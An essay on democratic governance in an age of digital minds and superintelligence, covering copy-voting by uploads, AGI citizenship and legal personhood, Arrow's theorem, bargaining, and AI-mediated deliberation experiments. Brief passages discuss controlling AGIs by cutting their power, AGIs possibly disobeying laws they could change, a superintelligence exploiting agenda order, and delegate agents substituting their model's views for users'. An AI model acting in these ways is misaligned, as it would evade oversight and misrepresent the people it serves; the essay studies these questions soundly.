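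Federalists reply that each decision should go to the lowest level that can handle it. In Arrhenius's examples, Icelanders should have no say over the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, but they should have a say over the hair spray Waco's teachers use if it destroys the ozone layer. Under a federal scheme, Waco would choose its textbooks and a world government would regulate the chemicals. This answers much of the objection about self-government, but it gives minorities less protection on questions that remain global, so federations often give small members extra voting weight. Wyoming has as many U.S. senators as California, which has more than sixty times its population, and a world senate on the same plan would be much more unequal.

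Governments at different levels will also disagree about which of them should handle what. A country that pollutes will call its factories a domestic matter, and a world parliament can find a global side to almost anything. A narrower alternative keeps existing electorates but forbids them to harm outsiders, and gives outsiders a vote only where some harm is unavoidable. The ban on harm would have protected the Mexicans without a world government. It wouldn't be enough for superintelligence if every way of building it put outsiders at risk. The case for a worldwide vote is therefore strongest for superintelligence and fairly weak for most of what governments do.

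### 701 to 700

Even a vote open to everyone needs a rule about who counts as a voter. Setting that rule has been fairly easy while every possible voter was human and took years to grow up. *Ideas wanted*, a post on the forum LessWrong announcing a project at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked what would happen to "one person, one vote" if people could copy themselves as software, and how much of democracy would be worth keeping.

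Suppose 1,000 people vote 700 to 300 for a tax on computing power. Ann, an upload who voted with the 300, makes 401 copies of herself and demands another vote. The copies have her memories and her opinion of the tax, so it now loses by 701 to 700. Without copying herself, Ann would have had to persuade 201 of her opponents. If one of the 700 is also an upload, he can make two copies and win by 702 to 701, and after that the result depends on who can afford more computers.

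Populations have always shifted elections by having children, but this is slow, and children often disagree with their parents. Digital minds could be copied much faster. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that ordinary democratic principles would then entitle digital minds to political control, including over taxes, welfare payments and property. An equal basic income would fall towards what a digital mind needs to survive, which may be far less than a human needs, so a human minority could starve even if the law treated everyone alike.

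Giving people votes in proportion to their stakes, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose, could make matters worse. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources. A digital mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human brain would live a thousand subjective years in one calendar year, so a law that shut it down for a year would deprive it of that much experience. On some measures, its stake would outweigh the combined stakes of 999 humans, even if it were never copied. In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a reader objects that Shulman and Bostrom's paper conflates beings with large individual claims and beings that are numerous. The difference matters for elections because a limit on copying would not reduce the voting power of a single being with an enormous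 stake.

### What would stop Ann?

In a later paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the making of minds.

Regulation keeps votes equal but limits reproductive freedom. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. They expect that societies would soon limit this, perhaps by making parents post a bond to cover each child's needs or by issuing permits under a quota. If we would accept such limits on ourselves, they argue, we may impose similar ones on digital minds. A bond protects the welfare budget, much as Yudkowsky's minimum living space does, but Ann would still win the election if she could afford 401 bonds. Under a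 quota that let the electorate grow by at most 1 per cent a year, even someone who obtained every permit would need about 34 years to add 401 voters to the original thousand.

Somebody would have to search private computers for illegal copies. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that reports only whether it found a crime and then forgets the search. They would also allow limits on the political power of illegal copies, to remove the incentive to make them. These limits would probably work, but they would penalise the copies for something Ann did, as laws against illegitimate children once penalised children for what their parents did.

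Under another remedy, which Shulman and Bostrom suggest, people could copy themselves freely but might have to divide their voting power with their copies. Ann and her copies would have 1/402 of a vote each, and the tax would pass by 700 to 300 as before. This seems fair just after the copying, when the 402 are close to being one person in many places, but much less fair thirty years later, when they have different jobs, friends and opinions and each still has only 1/402 of a neighbour's vote. The rule would also fix the total number of votes at whatever it was when copying began. If every member of a line made one copy in each generation and shared her vote with it, each would have 1/1,024 of a vote after ten generations, while members of lines that never copied would inherit full votes.

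Ann could get around the rule by designing 401 new minds that share nothing with her except her hatred of the tax. To prevent this, the law would have to make creators share votes with every mind they create. Applied to human families, that would leave two parents and three grown children with two votes among them. Few people would accept this, so the law would need to distinguish children from minds created to vote as their creator does, even though some parents also try to raise children who will vote as they do.

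If new digital minds had to wait 18 years to vote, Ann would have to plan that far ahead and support her copies in the meantime, and some of them might change their minds by the end. The burden would fall on the copies, who are mature adults from the start but would have to obey laws they had no say in. They would also dispute whether to count subjective or calendar time. At a thousand times human speed, 18 subjective years pass in under a week, which is no obstacle to Ann, while 18 calendar years would feel like 18,000. Shulman and Bostrom also expect there to be economic pressure to replace obsolete minds very quickly. Minds with such short lives could work, pay taxes and die before reaching voting age.

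Separate chambers would give humans and digital minds a house each and require both to approve a law. If Ann is the only upload among the original thousand, the human house backs the tax by 700 to 299 and the digital house rejects it by 402 to 0. Her copies don't give her the power to pass a law of her own, but she could have blocked the tax before making any, because she would have been the digital house's only voter. If that house later had a billion voters, each would have a tiny fraction of a human's influence, and those who copied themselves would still outvote those who didn't. Separate chambers are also hard to reconcile with a principle that Shulman and Bostrom endorse, that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status whatever material they run on. They note that equal moral status doesn't always require equal treatment. Even so, a lasting division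 of citizens by material needs a strong reason. The best reason is to protect a human minority, and a veto limited to matters such as subsistence and physical safety would do that with less unequal treatment.

No remedy preserves both equal votes and unlimited reproduction. A mixture of remedies seems least bad. Copies would share one vote at first, each would gain a full vote after a long wait, and a quota would limit how many could be waiting at once. This restricts reproduction for everyone and gives some adults less than a full vote for a time, but it doesn't create a permanent lower class of voters.

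All of these rules also assume that officials can count minds. A critical response on LessWrong, *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, finds Bostrom and Shulman's list too conservative and too anthropomorphic. It compares the list to an update of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for a world in which the Declaration's basic categories no longer apply. "Person" might be one of those categories, because if two of Ann's copies merge, or a thousand share one memory, there may be no correct number of voters. Officials could count computing power instead, but then whoever owned the most computing power would have the most votes.

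### AI systems as fellow citizens

Uploads began as people, but in *A democratic way of controlling artificial general intelligence*, the Finnish computer scientist Jussi Salmi (2022) considers what would happen if AIs that had never been human became citizens too. In his thought experiment, AGIs have their own values and goals, vote for representatives, and can hold office. He offers this as a way to control them. Society would hold the most important resources in common and divide them democratically, and it could punish an AGI for breaking the law by cutting off the AGI's electricity. The AGI would submit because it would be punished more heavily if it resisted.

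Salmi assumes there would be many AGIs and that they would disagree. They would have to negotiate, and some might do better by allying with humans than by uniting against them. He also assumes that AGIs don't constantly rewrite their own opinions, since nobody would form an alliance with a partner that could change its mind in an instant. He admits that a single all-powerful AGI would be harder to control, that an extremist group might seize the electricity supply, and that AGIs may be impossible to integrate.

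At first the AGIs would be a small minority, but Salmi expects that humans might become one later, and he thinks the law would then have to protect them. Disagreement among the AGIs would help the humans only if the AGIs were split fairly evenly. Suppose there are 1,000 human voters and 9,000 AGIs. The humans, voting together, can decide the result only if the larger group of AGIs has fewer than 5,000 members, or about 56 per cent of the AGIs. If 60 per cent of the AGIs agree, they have 5,400 votes and win without any human support. Copying makes such agreement likely because, as Bostrom and Shulman note, copies of an AI whose goals don't refer to itself all want the same thing. Salmi asks whether a million copies of one AGI should all be able to vote, but leaves the question open.

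Salmi's scheme is therefore most convincing while humans still run the power stations and AGIs are few and varied. Later, it would depend on the AGIs' willingness to obey laws they could change. Salmi assumes that AGIs would be good citizens, but engineers would have to build them that way.

Shulman and Bostrom consider doing this on purpose, by creating a supermajority of happy digital minds that want to protect humans and would design their successors to want the same. Protecting humans might take only a small share of resources. They think that if humans received 0.01 per cent of all resources and super-beneficiaries received the rest, humans might still find the outcome at least 90 per cent as good as having everything, because the total would be so large.

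They acknowledge that there may be something wrong with designing minds to consent. Parents teach their children to respect the law, but many people would object if a government engineered embryos to do so. An election also can't restrain a ruler who built the voters to support him. But every designer gives a mind some values, so designers can't really leave its politics to chance. A reasonable limit would let them build in respect for other people's basic rights and for election results, but not loyalty to a party, a company or a person.

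### Persons in law

A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties before the law, which doesn't have to include the right to vote. A corporation can own property and sue, and New Zealand has made the Whanganui River a legal person with human guardians, but neither can vote. A country could give AI systems legal personality and still keep them off the electoral roll. Legal personality would still affect politics, since an AI that can own money can spend it on a campaign or on making copies of itself.

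The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, separates a practical case for giving AI legal personality from a moral one. The practical case is that when a self-driving car kills someone and no human is clearly at fault, the victim's family could sue the car if it were a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most advanced robots such a status, as "electronic persons". Chesterman answers that suing a car is an empty formality if the car owns nothing, and that its manufacturer could use the car's legal status to avoid liability. Lawmakers could require such cars to hold insurance, but they can already require manufacturers to hold it.

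The moral case is that some beings deserve recognition for their own sake, even when it is inconvenient. Chesterman thinks no current AI has shown evidence of consciousness, and that fluent conversation isn't evidence, because people readily see feelings in anything with a voice and a name. He concludes that most legal systems could give AI legal personality, but that none has to and, for now, none should. He would reconsider if a machine did show lasting consciousness, empathy and accountability, because refusing might then repeat the past exclusion of slaves and women.

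Chesterman's practical argument is stronger than his moral one, because it holds whether or not machines are conscious. Bostrom and Shulman are less sure than he is about the moral question, and say it isn't obvious whether present or near-term AIs are conscious to some degree. Asking the systems won't settle it, because a company can train one to claim feelings or to deny them. Chesterman's standard may also be too strict. He describes a lawsuit on behalf of two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, in which the courts acknowledged the animals' intelligence but refused them personhood, reasoning that rights come with duties. Critics pointed out that babies are persons even though they have no duties. It is sensible to require accountability of a voter or an office-holder, but a being needs only the capacity to suffer to have a claim against torture.

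Boldizsár Szentgáli-Tóth's *Robotic Personhood and Its Potential Impact to Democracy* proposes sorting AIs into five levels to help work out which requirements a robot should meet to vote. Most democracies set no test of ability for adult humans, partly because officials have misused such tests. In the American South, they used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. People writing a test for machines would face the same temptation if they could guess how the machines that passed would vote, but without any test, anyone could register a chatbot.

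### Those who cannot vote

*Reimagining Democracy* raises the possibility of a lower voting age, observes that children too young to vote still have rights, as other species do in some cases, and asks whether future generations should have a "voice". Giving parents an extra vote for each child would let a couple with ten children cast twelve votes, and a company that had made a million immature digital minds cast a million. Lowering the voting age avoids this because it gives the vote to the child. Most children will also be able to vote eventually, which future people and animals can't expect.

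Nobody can ask future people what they want, and which of them will exist depends partly on what is decided now. There could be trillions of them, so if a trustee cast one vote for each, the living might never win a vote again. Arrhenius mentions representation by proxies as a possibility but doesn't work it out. A trustee with a narrow power, such as delaying any change that later generations couldn't undo, would not need to know how many people there will be or which policies they will prefer. The trustee would only need to assume that they will want some choices of their own. Living people would still appoint the trustee, and might choose someone who seldom objected.

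Animals have no opinions about constitutions, but pigs clearly don't want to suffer. Guardians like those of the Whanganui River could go to court on animals' behalf, so nobody would have to decide how many votes animals should get. The law already treats animals as property but requires owners to treat them humanely, so guardians would mostly help enforce existing rules. However, under most constitutions, a majority of human voters can repeal the protections that guardians enforce.

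## How could one decision be drawn from billions of people?

A society that has settled who may vote still needs a rule for turning the voters' opinions into one decision. With two options, it can count votes. With three or more, every way of counting has a weakness somebody can exploit.

### Three people and the Moon

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have to decide whether to preserve the Moon, mine it or build a city on it.

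- Ann's ranking is preserve, mine, city.
- Ben's ranking is mine, city, preserve.
- Cara's ranking is city, preserve, mine.

Preserving beats mining by two votes to one, mining beats a city by two to one, and a city beats preserving by two to one. If the three of them vote on two options at a time and drop the loser, the order of the votes determines the result. Starting with preserving against mining leads to a city, starting with mining against a city leads to preserving, and starting with a city against preserving leads to mining. Whoever sets that order can get any of the three results, even if the votes are counted honestly. A superintelligence that only set the order of the votes would have this power.

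Around 1950 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no cleverer way of counting removes the difficulty altogether. He considered rules that take everyone's ranking of the options and produce a ranking for society, without circles. He wanted such a rule to meet four conditions:

- It works for any rankings people happen to have.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, society does too.
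- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of a third. Economists call this independence.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences society follows whatever everyone else wants.

With two or more voters (but not infinitely many) and at least three options, no rule meets all four.

The Moon example contains most of the proof. A group is decisive if society sides with it even when everyone else disagrees. Suppose Ann and Ben together are decisive. Both prefer mining to a city, so society must too. If society also ranks preserving above a city, it has sided with Ann alone against the other two. Otherwise, it must rank mining above preserving, which means it has sided with Ben alone. By independence, it will do the same whenever people disagree about those two options in that way. Unanimity and independence also extend a group's power over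 one pair of options to every other pair. Any decisive group of two or more people therefore contains a smaller decisive group. The whole electorate is decisive by unanimity, so repeating this step eventually leaves one decisive person, who is a dictator.

Real voting rules usually violate independence. Suppose five people each give two points to their favourite option and one to their second choice. Three rank preservation first, mining second and the city third, while two rank mining first, the city second and preservation third. Mining wins with seven points to preservation's six. The city gets only two points and is nobody's favourite, but if it is taken off the ballot, preservation wins by three votes to two. Anyone allowed to add an option with no chance of winning could therefore reverse the result.

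Handing the decision to a superintelligence with its own ranking doesn't meet Arrow's conditions either. The machine isn't a voter, so it wouldn't be a dictator in Arrow's sense, but it would break the unanimity condition whenever every voter preferred one option to another and the machine's ranking put them in the opposite order.

### What greater intelligence could fix

Most bad collective decisions have more ordinary causes. Voters don't know what a policy will do and don't have time to find out, and nobody thinks of the compromise they would all have accepted. Greater intelligence would help with all of these, and Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) relies on it most heavily.

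Suppose an AI designs a city that fits inside the Moon's lava tubes and uses the excavated rock, leaving the surface as it is. If Ann, Ben and Cara all like this best, they can choose it unanimously, even though their rankings of the other three options still form a circle. Arrow's theorem still holds, because it covers every set of rankings people might have, but a society only has to deal with the rankings its people actually have.

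Discussion can also make circles less likely. Suppose everyone comes to see the options as points on a scale from least to most development, and likes each option less the further it lies from her favourite in either direction. Then, with an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option. Cara's ranking breaks this pattern because she prefers both extremes to mining, which lies in the middle. An AI might persuade her to think about the Moon differently, though she may have good reasons for preferring a wilderness or a great city to a quarry.

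Insincere voting could become more common. In the 1970s Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved that if three or more outcomes are possible, any voting rule that involves no chance and has no dictator will sometimes reward a voter for misreporting her preferences. Few voters today know enough about everyone else's plans to exploit this, but many more could if each had a superintelligent adviser. A machine that read people's preferences directly from their brains would prevent false ballots, but it would also replace voting.

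Another way to escape Arrow's conditions is to use more than rankings. If Cara hardly minds what happens and Ann would be heartbroken to lose the Moon, a rule could add up the strength of their preferences. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's weighted votes depend on such comparisons. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) call it a questionable assumption that one person's strength of preference can be weighed directly against another's. Better brain science might let us measure each person's feelings more accurately, but how many mild disappointments add up to one heartbreak would still be a moral question.

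### Sixty, thirty and ten

Suppose humanity has split into three blocs that must divide the energy of some distant stars. Homesteaders are 60 per cent of the population, Expanders are 30 per cent and Protectors are 10 per cent. For now, each bloc wants as much energy as it can get and values twice as much energy exactly twice as highly.

Under majority rule the Homesteaders can vote themselves everything. The mathematician John Nash's bargaining rule instead picks the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains. Each party's gain is measured from its fallback, which is what it would get without a deal. To count people rather than blocs, one raises each bloc's gain to the power of its share of the population. If the fallbacks are zero and the blocs receive h, e and p, the rule maximises h^0.6 × e^0.3 × p^0.1.

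Majority rule scores zero on this measure because it gives two of the blocs nothing. Equal thirds score 0.33, and a 60/30/10 division scores about 0.41, which is the maximum. At that division, weight divided by share is the same for every bloc, so moving a little energy from one bloc to another no longer raises the product.

The result depends heavily on the fallback. If the Homesteaders could seize half the energy without a deal, the rule would give them that half and divide the rest 60/30/10, leaving the Expanders with 15 per cent of the total and the Protectors with 5. A bargain that starts from the existing balance of power therefore mostly preserves it. Setting every fallback at zero would ignore differences in power, but that is a moral decision, and somebody must be able to enforce it.

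A third method is a moral parliament, which philosophers devised for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. She imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her confidence in it, and she does what they would agree on after bargaining. The same method can apply to a divided population. But if the delegates decide by simple majority, the Homesteaders, with 60 of the 100 delegates, never need to bargain. If the blocs had 45, 35 and 20 delegates, any two could form a majority, and the bloc of 20 would have as much leverage as the bloc of 45.

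One remedy is to let chance decide, so that each proposal's probability of passing equals its share of the votes. Delegates who dislike gambling would then agree in advance on a guaranteed 60/30/10 division. However, a lottery also gives a cruel bloc some chance of complete control, and the bloc can use that chance to extract concessions. Yudkowsky conceded in 2023 that a bargaining scheme that falls back on a random dictator had this fault.

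| Method | Homesteaders (60%) | Expanders (30%) | Protectors (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, if the largest bloc wants everything | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted Nash bargain, zero fallback | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Weighted Nash bargain, Homesteaders able to seize half | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Moral parliament with a lottery, before any deal | 60% chance of all | 30% chance of all | 10% chance of all |

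### When the blocs want different things

Dividing a pile of energy is the hardest case for compromise, because whatever one bloc gains another loses. People with different moral views often want different things, which lets them trade. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. He agrees to give up meat if she gives 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice for something the other cares about much more, and both think the world is better for it.

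Trade can even work between opponents. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. If the campaigns are equally effective, the donations cancel out. Both would rather see $2,000 go to Oxfam, so they send it there instead.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes how groups with different goals could divide space. Suppose most people want a pleasant future of a familiar kind, and a minority wants as much happiness as the universe can hold. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the minority could have every other galaxy within reach. Each group would get very nearly the best future it can imagine, even if the minority was small.

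Suppose the three blocs are dividing 100 galaxies, and the Homesteaders start with 60 per cent of each galaxy, the Expanders with 30 and the Protectors with 10. Homesteaders care only about the home galaxy. Expanders want as many galaxies as possible. Protectors want a ban everywhere on creating minds that suffer, which would reduce whatever the other blocs build by 2 per cent. The Homesteaders swap their holdings in the other 99 galaxies for the rest of the home galaxy, and the Protectors give up their holdings in return for the ban. The Homesteaders end up with 98 per cent of what they want, up from 60. The Expanders get 99 × 0.98, or about 97 per cent, up from 30, and the Protectors get everything they wanted.

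The starting point still matters when people can trade. If majority rule had given the Homesteaders all 100 galaxies, they would already have everything they cared about. They might let the Expanders have the distant galaxies for nothing, but nobody could offer them anything in exchange for a ban at home. Timing also matters. Forethought points out that people who bargained today might be content once they had enough ordinary goods, while people who are already very rich tend to want more in direct proportion to what is available, which makes them much harder to satisfy.

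Trade also needs trust. According to Ord, Victoria has to know that Paul is really eating vegetables and that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway. A contract can help with the first but not the second. A superintelligence that predicted people well could help with both, and Forethought expects that it could make contracts nobody can break.

Some moral views leave very little to trade. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both think worship is the most important thing in life, but they worship different gods. No act of worship can serve both gods, so either of them would gain more from a deal with Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment. Two groups that each want to fill the universe with a different, precisely specified kind of happy mind would also have very little to trade with each other.

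Threats are a more serious problem. Suppose the Homesteaders say that without a deal they will create suffering minds, which the Protectors would find as bad as losing 5 per cent of the original pile of energy. The Protectors' fallback falls from 0 to −5, and the Nash rule now gives them 5.5 per cent instead of 10, so they lose nearly half their share even though nobody carried out the threat. Unbreakable contracts make this worse, because they let people bind themselves to threats as well as promises. Forethought notes that if bad things count for more than good ones, spending even a small part of the universe's resources on carrying out threats could destroy most of its value. It is also unsure whether all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

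Individual rights partly solve this problem. A right not to be tortured, enforced before any bargaining begins, removes torture from the fallback, so nobody can demand concessions for refraining from it. The right has to protect everyone a bargainer cares about, including created minds and perhaps animals. If it protected only the bargainers, the Homesteaders could still make their threat.

Compromise also fails when people object to what others do, however far away they do it. If the Homesteaders thought it wrong for anyone to live as software, they would object to the Expanders doing so even in the most distant galaxy. Sen's paradox arises from preferences of this kind. A majority can also ban what it dislikes, even when the ban does little for the majority and deprives the minority of nearly everything.

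### Deep democracy

In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, John (2025) proposes that advanced AI should follow a process that responds to everything each person values and how strongly they value it, whereas an election counts only votes. John calls this "deep democracy" and offers it as the next-best choice for people who would like an AI to share their own values. Some of them won't have that option, while others think it would be wrong to impose their values on everybody, or fear that everyone would race to build their own AI first.

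John argues that under deep democracy 51 per cent of people could not get whatever they wanted at the expense of the other 49 per cent, and that even very unusual values would keep some place in the future. Deep democracy would also be a hedge against moral error. Suppose one use of resources is 1,000 times as valuable as any ordinary use, but only 1 per cent of people realise this. If majority rule devotes everything to ordinary uses, the future is worth 1 unit. If the minority gets to direct 1 per cent of the resources, the future is worth 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99, or about 11 units.

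That is a strong argument against plain majority rule. It is less persuasive to someone who is sure she belongs to the enlightened 1 per cent, because she would get 1,000 units if she were in charge. If she cared only about the average result, she would prefer even a 2 per cent chance of seizing control, worth at least 20 units, to a guaranteed 11. To change her mind, someone would have to convince her that she might be wrong, that fighting for control would destroy too much, or that she has no right to take it. The first two are partly factual questions, and people should be very uncertain about both.

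Critics also complain that deep democracy describes a result everyone would like but gives no procedure for reaching it. A procedure needs a fallback in case people don't agree, a way to compare how strongly they feel, and a defence against threats and exaggeration. People who share the ideal can disagree about each of these, and the choice can easily move half of one person's share to someone else. The Nash bargain is at least a definite proposal, but its fallback is still hard to justify.

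Another objection is that trade already responds to how much people want things and doesn't need a central process. If the poor have too little influence, a government can give them more money. Trade works well for goods that people can own separately, but less well for decisions that bind everybody, such as whether to build a dangerous technology. It also presupposes an initial division of property, which trade can't supply. Forethought also worries that a process designed to give people what they want may be a poor way of combining their best guesses about what is right, since some people may want something only because they have made a mistake.

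Deep democracy is most attractive for allocating divisible goods, where a small bloc can receive a small share. For decisions about how people may treat one another, it has the same problem as CEV, because it must give some weight even to a sadist's wishes about his neighbours. It therefore needs to rest on rights that bargainers can't trade away on other people's behalf.

### An AI that writes the compromise

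Much smaller experiments have tested whether AI can help people agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known one, which used a language model that is now several generations old. The system was called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. People in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five, each wrote a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system then used the predicted rankings to run a simulated election. The members themselves ranked a set of statements, criticised the winner, and ranked a revised set.

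To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each to act as mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for statements the others preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent, a modest lead over people who weren't professional mediators. The machine's statements were about a fifth longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers allowed for length. Another 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether they included the minority's view.

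The criticism stage helped too. Participants chose the revised statement over the original between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put effort into it, so the researchers had 50 further groups write critiques and then compare statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had seen the critiques. The groups ranked that version's statements higher. Groups also ended up less divided than they began, which didn't happen when people exchanged opinions without the machine. Tessler and colleagues repeated the main findings in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

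The election inside the machine can use the Schulze method, a form of ranked voting. If one option beats every other head to head, it wins. If the results form a circle, the method compares the strength of chains of victories. Like other practical voting rules, it does not satisfy Arrow's independence condition. The model that drafts the candidate statements also sets the agenda, since only those statements can win. The researchers prevented exact repeats but took no other steps to make the statements diverse.

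In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues report that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minorities more than their share. That might be welcome in a statement of common ground, but less so in a decision about how to divide money. The researchers also worry that the AI would write bland statements for very large groups, and that nobody could easily check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions included some the AI had invented.

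They suggest seating 1,000 people at 100 virtual tables of ten and finding a statement for each table. The 100 statements would then be combined in groups of ten, and the ten results combined into one. People could inspect the statements at every stage. Eight billion people would need ten rounds of the same method.

But a hierarchy can distort opinion. If six votes out of ten decided the outcome at each table and each later stage, a group with six members at six tables in each of six clusters would control the result with 216 people out of 1,000. Over ten rounds, about 0.6 per cent of humanity (0.6¹⁰) could be enough. This is the worst case, and the Habermas Machine looks for statements that everyone can accept rather than bare majorities. Random seating would make such an outcome extremely unlikely, if people could verify it was random.

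Some critics doubt that agreement should be the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an argument by Volpe that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas never thought discussion should be organised to produce consensus. A statement everyone can sign may leave out the disagreement the public most needs to resolve. A legislature can pass a law over objections and record the dissent, but rewarding a mediator for approval encourages wording that hides the objections.

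The whole study involved 5,734 people, or about one in 1.4 million of the world's population. They were answering researchers' questions, and no law depended on the answers, so they had little reason to lie, threaten or hold out for more. The results are good evidence that AI can draft a compromise for a small group acting in good faith, but they are almost no evidence of how it would cope with three blocs dividing the stars.

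### Agents that deliberate for you

The Habermas Machine still required each person to write, read and vote, and billions of people can't do that for every decision. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, tried handing the work to AI agents. On their public website, an agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. It joins discussions at intervals she chooses, on topics where it rates its information about her as sufficient. It writes an opinion in her name, may propose a group statement, and ranks everybody's proposals. The site picks a winner using the Schulze method and recalculates the result whenever someone adds a statement or edits an opinion. A weekly email shows the user the agent's action that seems most likely to have misrepresented her.

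By the time of the report, the site had 159 agents, 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions. The researchers scored how similar the opinions within a discussion were, with higher scores meaning more alike. Opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents working alone began with the same four words. Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote equally uniform opinions, and agents with longer notes didn't write more distinctive ones.

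Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people willing to do one may hold more distinctive views. Similar wording can also hide different positions, or reflect real agreement. Low and colleagues still take the pattern as a hint that the language model's own leanings were replacing what the agents knew about their users. If a world election were held this way, eight billion ballots might largely repeat one model's opinion.

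They also compared ten ways of producing a final statement across ten discussions, using two language models as judges. No method was best at both representing the agents and giving policymakers something they could act on. Politicians already face this difficulty, and using faster agents doesn't remove it.

### Public input to an AI's rules

AI companies have consulted the public about how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. As Ovadya and colleagues describe it, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for an AI to follow. Anthropic removed duplicates, edited the principles slightly and trained a research model on them. It later used one clause in training a model it released to the public. Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ran early experiments of their own.

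Ovadya and colleagues define six levels of democratic control, which help show how much power such exercises transfer. Their example is rules about AI persuasion. At level 1, a public process recommends rules, and the company interprets the recommendations as it likes. At level 2, the public writes complete rules that take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure it fixed beforehand. Level 3 removes the veto. At level 4, the company also gives up control over when to consult, for instance by promising a binding process whenever a certain condition is met. Anthropic's exercise fits level 1, since the company chose the question, when to ask it and what to do with the answer.

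Ovadya and colleagues would also judge the process itself by asking whether participants represent the population and understand the issue, whether the process can withstand manipulation, and whether the company is technically and legally able to bind itself. That last requirement is the hardest for a company developing superintelligence, because a promise to obey a public vote means little if the company will soon be more powerful than any court that could enforce it.

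Governments could bind themselves more easily, and at least one political party has begun to use similar tools. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026), a report on a workshop held in Seoul that July, describes Team Mirai, a Japanese party that collects citizens' complaints and ideas through an AI chatbot and tries to turn them into law. Elected politicians in an ordinary parliament still decide what to do about them.

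Voting on a model's written principles would also leave many other choices to its developers. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that the public has a stake in whether anyone should build a system for a given purpose, what data it learns from, who labels the data, and what its training rewards. They propose treating the finished AI as a voting rule, since it too turns people's conflicting preferences into an outcome. One could then test it against conditions like Arrow's, for example by checking whether it ever acts against a preference that all the affected people share.

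This would give auditors something precise to measure, although they would first have to know what people preferred. Bachmann and colleagues accept that some groups may deserve more weight than others at particular stages, as patients might in decisions about a medical system. They want those weights settled democratically, perhaps by a council with expert advisers. But somebody would have to choose the council and decide how to count its votes.

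## Could a superintelligence rightly decide who decides?

Before a vote, someone has to decide which matters are put to a vote. Suppose Ann wants to make a thousand copies of herself, and her town insists that the town should decide whether she may. A superintelligence might settle who decides such matters better than any council, but whether it would have the right to depends partly on the job people gave it.

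| Role | What the AI does about Ann's copies | Authority it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Predicts what the copies would do to rents, elections and each other | People's justified trust in its knowledge |
| Drafter | Writes a rule on copying for people to adopt or reject | A commission to write, while someone else has the right to adopt |
| Arbiter | Rules that the choice belongs to Ann, or to the town | A right to settle the question for the losing side too |
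| Enforcer | Shuts down Ann's computers, or stops the town from doing so | A right to use force within limits that others set |
| Ruler | Decides whether Ann may copy herself, and changes the rules if it likes | A right to be obeyed on any matter |

The role of adviser has the fewest requirements. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) surveys what makes someone an epistemic authority, meaning someone whose judgement others have reason to rely on. Some philosophers require such an authority to hold beliefs and give reasons, while others require only that it be better placed to supply reliable knowledge. On one definition, it must also be able and willing to help the person who relies on it, so a machine that knew everything about copying would not be an authority for Ann if it couldn't or wouldn't help her.

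Courts have already tried to separate advice from decisions. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, to inform a sentence but not to determine it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* observes that this arrangement works because judges can still form their own view. COMPAS was easy to second-guess, since later research found it no more accurate than untrained volunteers who had very little information. A judge would rarely dare to overrule an adviser that had been right ten thousand times in a row, and would usually be wrong if she did.

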